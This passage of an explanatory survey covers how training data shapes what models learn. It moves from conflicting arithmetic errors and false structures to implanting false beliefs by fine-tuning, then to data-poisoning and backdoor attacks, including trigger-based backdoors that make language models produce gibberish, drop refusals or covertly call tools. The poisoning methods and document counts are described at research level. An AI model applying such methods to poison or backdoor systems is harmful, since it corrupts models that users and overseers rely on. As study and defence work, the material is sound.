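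The difference also affected the models' written answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap would arise even if the models had no preference, because the random errors were split among many alternatives.

### Does the model prefer the shorter explanation?

The loss function doesn't explain the nine-point advantage, because frequency matching minimises the loss for both kinds of error. Krestnikov designed the experiments around a possible explanation from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, so one can ask how long the shortest description of the training data would be. For data with two conflicting systems, the length has four parts:

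total length = correct rules + false rules + a record of which system produced each answer + any details that the rules leave open

A coherent false rule adds little to this total because it needs to be described only once. Random errors add much more because each must be recorded separately. If each error is drawn from 12 equally likely possibilities, recording which one occurred takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so 5,000 problems need about 18,000 bits. Perhaps training favours whichever system has the shorter description, which would explain why random errors lose probability and coherent ones don't.

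It also predicts that the correct answer's advantage grows as the description of the false system gets longer. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

In one test, the data contained several false rules, and a random draw decided which rule produced the wrong answer to each problem. Recording the choice takes one bit per problem with two rules and 3.3 bits with ten. In models with 3.5 million parameters, the correct answer beat a single wrong one 47.0% of the time with one rule, 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. This apparent preference for the correct answer came from dividing the same probability among more wrong answers. The correct answer's share against all the wrong answers combined was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The first version of the paper had treated the rise from 47.0% to 90.1% as its main evidence for the compression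 account.

The other test used a single false rule that added an offset from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. A longer table made the rule longer to describe without making it random. As the table grew from 1 to 64 offsets, the correct answer's share against the recorded wrong answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the 86-million-parameter model. Its share against all the wrong answers the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't fully learned the table spreads its probability over several offsets, so each one again gets little probability by itself.

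Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference depends on description length and now treats compression only as an interpretation. The revised paper also withdraws two other claims, because coherent errors do not do better than correct answers once length is taken into account, and the preference against random errors does not appear at every model size.

### Wrong answers that the model can learn to predict

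A later experiment kept the same list of possible wrong answers and changed only the method of choosing among them. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added to the correct answer. For example, if the offset for a final 7 is +6, the training data give 37 × 24 as 894 instead of 888, and the model can learn to expect the same offset whenever that number ends in 7.

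Krestnikov tested these models on new problems with solutions of equal length. The correct answer's share was:

| Wrong answers | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable choice of offset | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

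When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. When it depended on a calculation over all the numbers in the problem, none of the models learned it, and the share was 53% to 56%, as with random errors. Since that last system follows an exact rule, the share apparently depends on whether the model can learn to predict the wrong answer, not on whether a rule exists.

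The shares of 43% to 45% may mean that the model shifted towards the false system, or only that it was less certain of the correct arithmetic. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer that the rule selected, so much of the lost probability had gone to other wrong answers. The models trained on random errors were also trained on different problems from those trained on learnable errors, and the two groups may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

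### Frequency, an exception and the limits of the evidence

Changing the mixture had a much larger effect than any of this. When 60% of the solutions followed the coherent false rule and 40% were correct, models with 3.5 million parameters assigned the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. With 80% false solutions, they did so in 90%. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so these counts aren't inflated by probability being split among several wrong answers.

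Random errors had less influence than their number would suggest. With four wrong solutions for each correct one, a model that matched the frequencies in its data would give the correct answer 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when all solutions had the same length.

One coherent rule was an exception. In the experiment with the table of offsets, the shortest table had a single offset, so the rule always added the same number. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although there was only one wrong answer and the lengths matched. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but one possibility is that the correct multiplications elsewhere in the data outnumbered the false ones. In another experiment, the solutions with coherent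 errors included checks that drew on a different kind of mathematics, and the correct solution won 60% to 71% of pairs. A false rule may do worse when it has to fit with correct material around it.

The evidence outside mathematics is limited. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names consistently replaced, so that France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so again they didn't filter out the consistent falsehood. Random replacements allowed too many possible wrong paragraphs to calculate a meaningful share.

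All of these results come from a preprint by a single author, Krestnikov, who also ran the replications at larger sizes. Many of the results for the larger models rest on two training runs. The network's design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 gave the correct answer 51.2% of the time against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a model of almost the same size built like the newer Qwen3. The largest model is still small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

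### When a false rule fits every example

In these experiments, no single rule could fit all the training data. A false rule is harder to notice if it fits every training example. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, imagine someone learning the word for "fire truck" in a foreign language from photographs. Every photograph of a fire truck happens to include a small horizontal blue line, and no other photograph does. The word could mean "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line", and the learner can't tell which from the photographs. Testing the learner on similar photographs wouldn't help, because all four meanings give the right answer every time.

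Thesing and colleagues call a rule like "blue line" a false structure, meaning that it gives the same label as the true rule on every training example but a different label on some other inputs.

They then built a simple case in which each input consists of two numbers. The true rule uses only the first number, x, which lies between about 0.74 and 1. The label is 1 if 20/x, rounded up, is odd, and 0 if it is even. For x = 0.9, 20/x is about 22.2, which rounds up to 23, so the label is 1. For x = 0.85, it is about 23.5, which rounds up to 24, so the label is 0. Over the whole range, the label alternates across seven intervals. The second number also reveals the label, because it is 0.0001 when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0.

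Two networks, one trained on seven examples and the other on 5,000, both learned to use the second number. They gave correct answers when that number was present but failed when it was always 0. When the training data didn't contain this clue, 5,000 examples were too few to learn the true rule, but 10,000 were enough. Thesing and colleagues had proved that a network of this size could represent the true rule, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why the networks used the clue.

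Their other experiment used 32-by-32-pixel images of a light stripe, three pixels wide, on a dark background. The network had to classify the stripe as horizontal or vertical. In the 60 training images, every pixel was darker by 0.01 if the stripe was horizontal and lighter by 0.01 if it was vertical, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. People can't see this difference, but it adds up over 1,024 pixels. The stripe contributes 96 to the sum of the pixel values, so the total is about 86 for a horizontal stripe and 106 for a vertical one. A network can solve the task by checking whether the total exceeds 96, without using the stripe's direction.

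The trained network classified 100% of 1,000 new images correctly when the brightness followed the same pattern, and 0% when the pattern was reversed. With a smaller difference in brightness, the figures changed slightly, to 98.5% and 0.6%, so the network wasn't using exactly the rule about the total. Even in this simple case, it is hard to tell which false structure a network has learned.

Thesing and colleagues conjecture that false structures explain both why image classifiers work so well and why tiny changes to an image can make them misclassify it. Their experiments fall well short of establishing this, since they used a few small networks and clues designed to be easy to learn. But the experiments do show that a network can learn the simpler of two rules when both fit the data. Simplicity may matter more in these experiments than in Krestnikov's because one rule is enough to fit all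 the data, whereas Krestnikov's models had to represent two.

### Style and the reliability of the source

Conflicting claims in ordinary text often come from different kinds of source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the kind of source affects which claim a language model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birth dates and two universities. For each person, five short biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. After fine-tuning Llama-2 on these biographies, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

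| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the version in the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching the style of the test. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Splitting isn't a problem here, because each style had only one version of a fact. But the score records only which version was more likely, not how much more likely it was.

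Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text go with claims that the rest of the data support. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added biographies in a neutral style. When the neutral texts supported both groups equally, the model had no preference. When they supported one group nine times as often, the model preferred that group's claims even about people the neutral texts did not cover. Adding neutral texts could also remove the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style, and reversed it when they supported the novels nine times as often. This suggests that a model's preference for a style depends on the data it has seen, although the experiments changed only the fine-tuning data.

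*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect with labels that had no prior meaning. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by aliases. Separate statements, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags, linked each alias to a person. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did.

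In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about a new alias better if the statement about it had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the model must have learned to treat the tags differently in the first. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs and became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

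A source's record could outweigh the evidence about a particular claim. In a variation of the first stage, the tags were correct for 95% of the statements and wrong for the rest. The model relied more on false statements with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. A false claim can therefore gain influence by appearing to come from a usually reliable source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the explanation may lie in how updates from different examples interact. If the gradient from a statement points in a similar direction to the gradient from a related question, learning the statement also improves the answer. They found that these gradients were more closely aligned for the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on the new statements. Larger batches weakened the effect, as expected if this explanation is right, but they also lowered accuracy overall, so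 the test isn't conclusive. It is still unclear why the model, when asked directly who an alias stood for, did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one.

### Fine-tuning on documents that assert false facts

A pretrained model has already learned answers to many questions, so a false claim in its fine-tuning data has to compete with them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model can learn such claims. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all presented a false claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

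They repeated this for 24 claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
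| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a claim deeply if it applies the claim in other contexts, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true one. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked models for a smart-oven program, safety advice for commercial kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models usually gave answers consistent with the implanted claims, except when those claims were obviously false.

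Most of the claims also persisted when challenged directly. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. Four rounds of debate with another model usually didn't change its position. Longer reasoning also made little difference in a test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Stating the false claim only in a prompt also influenced models' answers, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged.

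The obvious falsehoods were much less stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted fairly well how successfully the claim was taught, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible ones needed the most.

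Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true from false statements using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true. A stricter test, on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, looked for any consistent difference between true statements and implanted falsehoods. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probes may have picked up peculiarities of the generated documents.

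The apparent credibility of the source made little difference here. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and got nearly the same results, though replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. The small effect of source credibility seems to conflict with the findings on reliable tags, but here all the generated documents about a claim agreed with one another, so the model had no chance to learn during fine-tuning that one kind of source was more reliable. Consistency between the documents mattered more than the credibility of their sources, and greater variety among them helped the model apply the claim in other contexts.

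Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to accept false claims in general. They fine-tuned it on documents about many different false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then placed new claims there and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a rule to trust text in that part of the prompt and applied it to claims it had never seen, although these came from the same generator as the training claims.

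This broader training produced weaker beliefs than fine-tuning on a single claim, especially when a user pushed back. It also worked less well for events that happened after the model's training data ended, the kind of claim that no probe had detected in the stricter test by Slocum and colleagues. With no earlier knowledge of these events, the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger found, however, that fine-tuning on a single claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, even though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

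## How can a few chosen examples change a whole model?

In fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a false claim usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to take hold. An attacker who chooses examples for their effect may need far fewer, because some training examples change a model much more than others.

### The attacker's problem contains the victim's

Researchers usually describe poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem. The attacker picks examples to achieve one goal, knowing that the victim will then train on them to achieve another. In slightly simplified notation, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write it as:

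choose P to maximise W(V, θ̂)

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(C ∪ P, θ)

The second line is ordinary training on C ∪ P, the clean training data C combined with the poisoned examples P. θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the training loss, and θ̂ is the set of parameters the victim ends up with. In the first line, W measures how well the attack has worked, using separate clean data V. An attacker who wants to degrade the model generally uses its error on ordinary inputs as W, while one who wants a particular stop sign misread computes W on that sign alone. P is also limited, for example by a maximum number of examples or a range for their values.

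The attacker can only affect W through θ̂, so in principle they must retrain the model to see the effect of each small change to a poisoned example, which takes a lot of computation. For simple models, they can calculate how the parameters will shift without retraining. The gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum, and after the poisoned example moves slightly, it must be zero again at the new minimum. This condition gives a set of linear equations for the shift. Biggio and colleagues used a version of this method to alter their image of a digit step by step.

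The shortcut doesn't work for deep networks because their loss has no single minimum that training is sure to reach. An exact solution would have to trace the effect of each poisoned example through the whole training run. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable in *Witches' Brew*, so attacks on deep networks use approximations.

### Leverage in a regression with three points

A very small regression shows why the choice of example matters so much. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, a straight line through the origin, and training chooses the slope w that minimises the squared error. The solution is

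w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²)

The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give 14/14, a slope of 1. Now add one false example with y = 0:

| Added example | Slope | Leverage of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 14/15 = 0.93 | 1/15 = 7% |
| (3, 0) | 14/23 = 0.61 | 9/23 = 39% |
| (10, 0) | 14/114 = 0.12 | 100/114 = 88% |

Leverage measures how much an example's position lets it determine the fit. In this model it is the example's share of the sum of x², and the new slope is a weighted average:

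new slope = (1 − leverage) × old slope + leverage × (y/x of the added example)

An example far from the origin has high leverage because a small change in slope makes a large difference to the prediction there. The single example (10, 0) does as much damage as 100 copies of (1, 0).

High leverage alone is harmless, and adding (10, 10) would leave the slope at 1. Even large errors at high leverage can cancel if they are random. Adding both (10, 0) and (10, 20), whose errors are -10 and +10, also leaves the slope at 1, but adding two copies of (10, 0) lowers it to 0.07. An attacker can put examples where leverage is high and make all their errors point the same way, whereas random errors are rarely all at high leverage or all in the same direction.

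An attacker who can only change existing labels still benefits from choosing carefully which ones to change. Changing (1, 1) to (1, 0) lowers the slope to 13/14, or about 0.93. Changing (3, 3) to (3, 0) lowers it to 5/14, or about 0.36.

Absolute loss limits the influence of an unusual label, as in the earlier example with 1, 1, 1 and 5, but not that of an unusual input. With this loss, adding the false point (1, 0) leaves the slope at 1. But if the false point is (10, 0), raising the slope by 0.1 reduces the total error on the three true points by 0.6 and increases the error on the false one by 1. The best slope is therefore 0, which is even worse than with squared loss.

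### Estimating the influence of one example

In larger models, leverage is harder to see. An influence function estimates how one training example affects a prediction without training the model again. Statisticians developed the method for small linear models in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For a training set of n examples, the estimated effect of removing example z is

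change in loss on a test input ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction of parameter change that would worsen the fit to z fastest, and g(test) is the same gradient for the test input. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. The ᵀ turns g(test) into a row, so the product is a single number. If that number is positive, removing z would make the test prediction worse, so z was helping.

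An example tends to have more influence when its loss is high, because g(z) is then usually large. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples therefore tend to matter more. Influence also depends on the factor H⁻¹, which generalizes leverage by giving extra weight to directions that the rest of the data constrain only weakly.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes. In the regression above, removing (1, 0) raises the slope by 0.067, and the method predicts 0.062. Removing (10, 0) raises it by 0.877, but the method predicts only 0.108. Even in a model this simple, the estimate is far off for the most damaging example. Koh and Liang note that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

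Deep networks also violate the formula's assumption that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and a second run from a different random start may end in a different one. Training also often stops before reaching the bottom of a valley. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions, in which case the calculation needs an artificial correction to H.

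Koh and Liang tested this on a network for handwritten digits that hadn't finished converging. The predicted and actual changes in loss were still closely correlated (0.86). But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after removing each example they continued training from the existing parameters. The result therefore doesn't show that the estimates would hold for large networks trained from scratch.

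Koh and Liang also used influence functions to choose changes to training images. A pretrained Inception network turned photographs of dogs and fish into features, and only its last layer was trained, on 1,800 images. This is equivalent to training a simple linear classifier, which suits the theory much better. Before any changes, the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked those 591 one at a time. Altering a single training image, too slightly for anyone to see, reversed the prediction for 57% of them. Altering two reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one.

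One of the most effective training images to alter showed both a dog and a fish, and the model classified it with less confidence than any other. An invisible change to that image reversed the model's predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog.

### Poisoning predictions of doses, loans and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much general damage chosen examples can do to linear regression. They used real datasets to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as well as interest rates on Lending Club loans and the sale prices of houses. From each dataset they took 1,400 records, used a third of them for training, and added enough poisoned records to make up between 4% and 20% of the training set. At 20%, the training set had about 117 poisoned records and 467 real ones.

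In the main tests, the attacker knew the training data and the type of model. Every poisoned value had to stay within the range of the real data, so a point like (10, 0) in the small example would not be allowed. The attack took real records, moved their answers to or towards the opposite end of the range, and then adjusted the records step by step to increase the model's error.

In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. Because the errors are squared, this means the typical error grew about twelvefold. The effect varied a lot between datasets. With LASSO, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, poisoning 20% of the data raised the error to as much as 0.369 on house prices but only 0.038 on loans. All values were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller on loans because a straight-line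 model already fits the loan data poorly. When the real records lie close to a line, a poisoned record can be much further from it than they are.

The attacker's choice of objective, W, also made a large difference. On house prices, an attack that tried to maximise the error on the training data reached an error of only 0.052, but the same attack reached 0.369 when it tried to maximise the error on separate data. This may be because the model had 275 features and only about 467 clean training records, so its error on those records was a poor estimate of its error on new houses.

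For warfarin, the 20% attack on LASSO changed the predicted dose by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% poisoning, about 40 records, the dose changed by at least 75% for half of patients. A clinic that compared these predictions with the doses its patients needed would probably notice the errors. The attacker in the experiment also controlled a larger share of the data than many real attackers could expect to.

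The attacker did not need the exact training data. Poison designed on a substitute dataset caused between about half and nearly twice as much error as the original attack. A much faster method, which mainly needed the averages and correlations in the data, was usually somewhat weaker, although it beat the main attack by 11% in one case. A defence proposed in the same paper largely prevented the damage by repeatedly leaving out the records that fitted the model worst.

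### Wrong labels and the resistance of neural networks

Attacks on classifiers can use the same principles with much smaller changes to the data. The best targets for a label-flip attack are examples whose new labels move the boundary between two classes a long way, like (3, 3) in the small regression.

The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues did most of its damage by altering an image after flipping its label. It straightened the lower stroke of a 7 labeled "1", which made the 7 look a little like a 1.

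Later researchers found it hard to repeat this with neural networks. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded in 2017 that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms. This makes sense for attacks on overall accuracy, since a large network can often memorise a few bad examples with little effect on other inputs. But an attacker who wants only one input misclassified can exploit this ability to memorise, most simply by adding that input to the training set with the wrong label.

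### Clean-label poisoning of a single image

Adding a mislabelled copy only works if nobody checks the labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses correctly labelled images instead. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people, but the network's internal features for it are almost the same as for the fish. A human reviewer correctly labels it "dog". When the network learns to give this image that label, it tends to give the fish the same label because the two images have such similar features.

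Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the same task as Koh and Liang, training only the last layer. One altered image was enough for each of 1,099 targets. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have been unlikely to reveal the attack. They point out that a perfect success rate isn't typical. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could always fit the altered image exactly.

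When all the layers could learn, a single altered image no longer worked. The network changed its early layers so that the altered image moved back among the other images in its class, away from the target, and the boundary between the classes barely moved. With about 50 altered images, each containing a faint copy of the target, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time, though training still started from a pretrained network.

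*MetaPoison* reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch, and Geiping and colleagues made such attacks practical on a much larger dataset. Their method alters a group of correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient the target image would produce if it had the attacker's chosen label. Training on these images teaches the network the wrong answer for the target, even though the target is not in the training set.

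On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images made a newly trained network misclassify its target 80% of the time. Because the dataset has over a million images, even this small fraction is more than 500 images. Preparing the altered images took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for *MetaPoison*.

The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know what kind of network the victim would use. In tests on CIFAR-10, images designed for one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against that type but only 8% against a quite different type. Designing them for several types at once raised the 8% to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its models from the user. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them,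 though they tried only one target.

The success of such attacks depends heavily on the training set-up. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the attack by Shafahi and colleagues under conditions close to the original, and it succeeded 92% of the time. The success rate fell to 51% when the victim randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, which is standard practice, and to 7% when the trained model was given a mirrored copy of the target photograph. Some of the supposedly clean images were also too distorted to recognise.

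That attack succeeded only 1.33% of the time in a test where networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 images. In the same test, the gradient-based attack by Geiping and colleagues succeeded 26% of the time. That is far below its best results on ImageNet, but it shows that training from scratch doesn't rule out clean-label poisoning.

### Why backdoors need so few examples

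A backdoor uses a feature that ordinary data don't contain, so no clean examples contradict the new association. The small regression shows this if we add a second input, t, which is 0 in all the clean data, so that the model becomes y = wx + vt. If the attacker adds a single example with x = 1, t = 1 and y = 0, training can fit all four examples perfectly with w = 1 and v = −1, and the added example alone determines v. Predictions for ordinary inputs stay exactly right, but setting t to 1 lowers any prediction by 1.

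Rare groups of people can have the same kind of influence without any attacker. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon return to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 who hadn't, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four remaining children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

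The landmark experiments on backdoors date from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. Its networks, including one for handwritten digits, matched the best available on the customer's own data but misbehaved on inputs chosen by the attacker. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can create a backdoor without controlling training, by adding about 50 poisoned images to a set of 600,000. Their trigger could also be a physical object. In one demonstration, the system recognised different people as the same person when they wore a particular pair of reading glasses, while another pair had no effect. Five poisoned images were enough when the attacker only needed the system to respond to inputs close to one chosen image.

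These early attacks could pair the trigger with a wrong label, which gives the model a clear association to learn. Backdoor attacks that must keep the labels correct proved more fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues retested two of these attacks, which succeeded 86% and 69% of the time under conditions close to the original ones. In a common test using models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the rates were 1% and 2.67%. The size of the trigger in the image also strongly affected success.

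## How many poisoned examples does a language model need to see?

Language models learn from far more data than image classifiers do, and much of it comes from web pages that strangers can edit. Larger models usually train on more text, so they are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

### 250 documents were enough at every size tested

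In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of each size trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran every combination three times.

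The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can only be measured once the model has learned to refuse them. They tracked the perplexity of the generated text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step would give a perplexity of 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

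The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poisoning rate of 420,000 / 260,000,000,000, or 0.00016%. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

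| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Anyone who assumed that an attack takes 0.1% of the data would have overestimated the effort for the largest model about 600-fold.

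The number of poisoned documents needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250. With only three quantities tested, the experiment could have missed a doubling of that number between the smallest and largest models, so it can't show that the number is exactly constant. But the training data grew 22-fold over the same range, so the number needed clearly didn't grow in proportion.

### Timing, concentration and fine-tuning

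Souly and colleagues tested other factors with less compute by resuming training from published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how many clean batches came between the poisoned ones. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

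Concentrating the poisoned examples in fewer batches made them less effective. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned ones are spread over ten batches if they make up 10% of each, but only two if they make up 50%. Since each batch produces one update, Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned batches. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread too thinly for this to matter.

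The stage of pretraining had little effect on how quickly Pythia learned the backdoor. The researchers took the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each version on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, though the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula in which that number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other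 formulas could also fit the results. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune, the language-switching backdoor exceeded 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

The order of the examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Poison worked best when scattered at random. If all of it came first, the clean examples that followed largely removed the backdoor. If all of it came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not, even though 20 could teach the backdoor when they came first. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The learning rate also had a strong effect. Changing it raised the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90.

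Newer work supports counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data, but the thresholds differ. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, in which the backdoor made an agent (a model that can operate other software) use a tool without the user's knowledge. The runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate, and 750 examples could make up 49% of the data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input instead of a particular string, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one training method.

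### What earlier studies had measured

Earlier researchers usually reported the poisoning rate. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes backdoors from poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the gibberish backdoor also worked at 0.001%. But as Souly and colleagues point out, all the models in that study trained on the same number of tokens, whatever their size. Each poisoning rate therefore meant the same number of poisoned documents for every model, so comparing the models couldn't show whether the rate or the number mattered. The models also completed only 5% of the full training run for OLMo, the open model on which the study was based.

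*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison after pretraining, using 24 models from eight families with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, it concluded that they are. Earlier results had been mixed. When researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the Tk-Instruct model to read negative reviews as positive, the smallest made the planted mistake 40% of the time and the two larger ones nearly always. When the aim was to make the same models produce useless answers, the largest was the hardest to poison.

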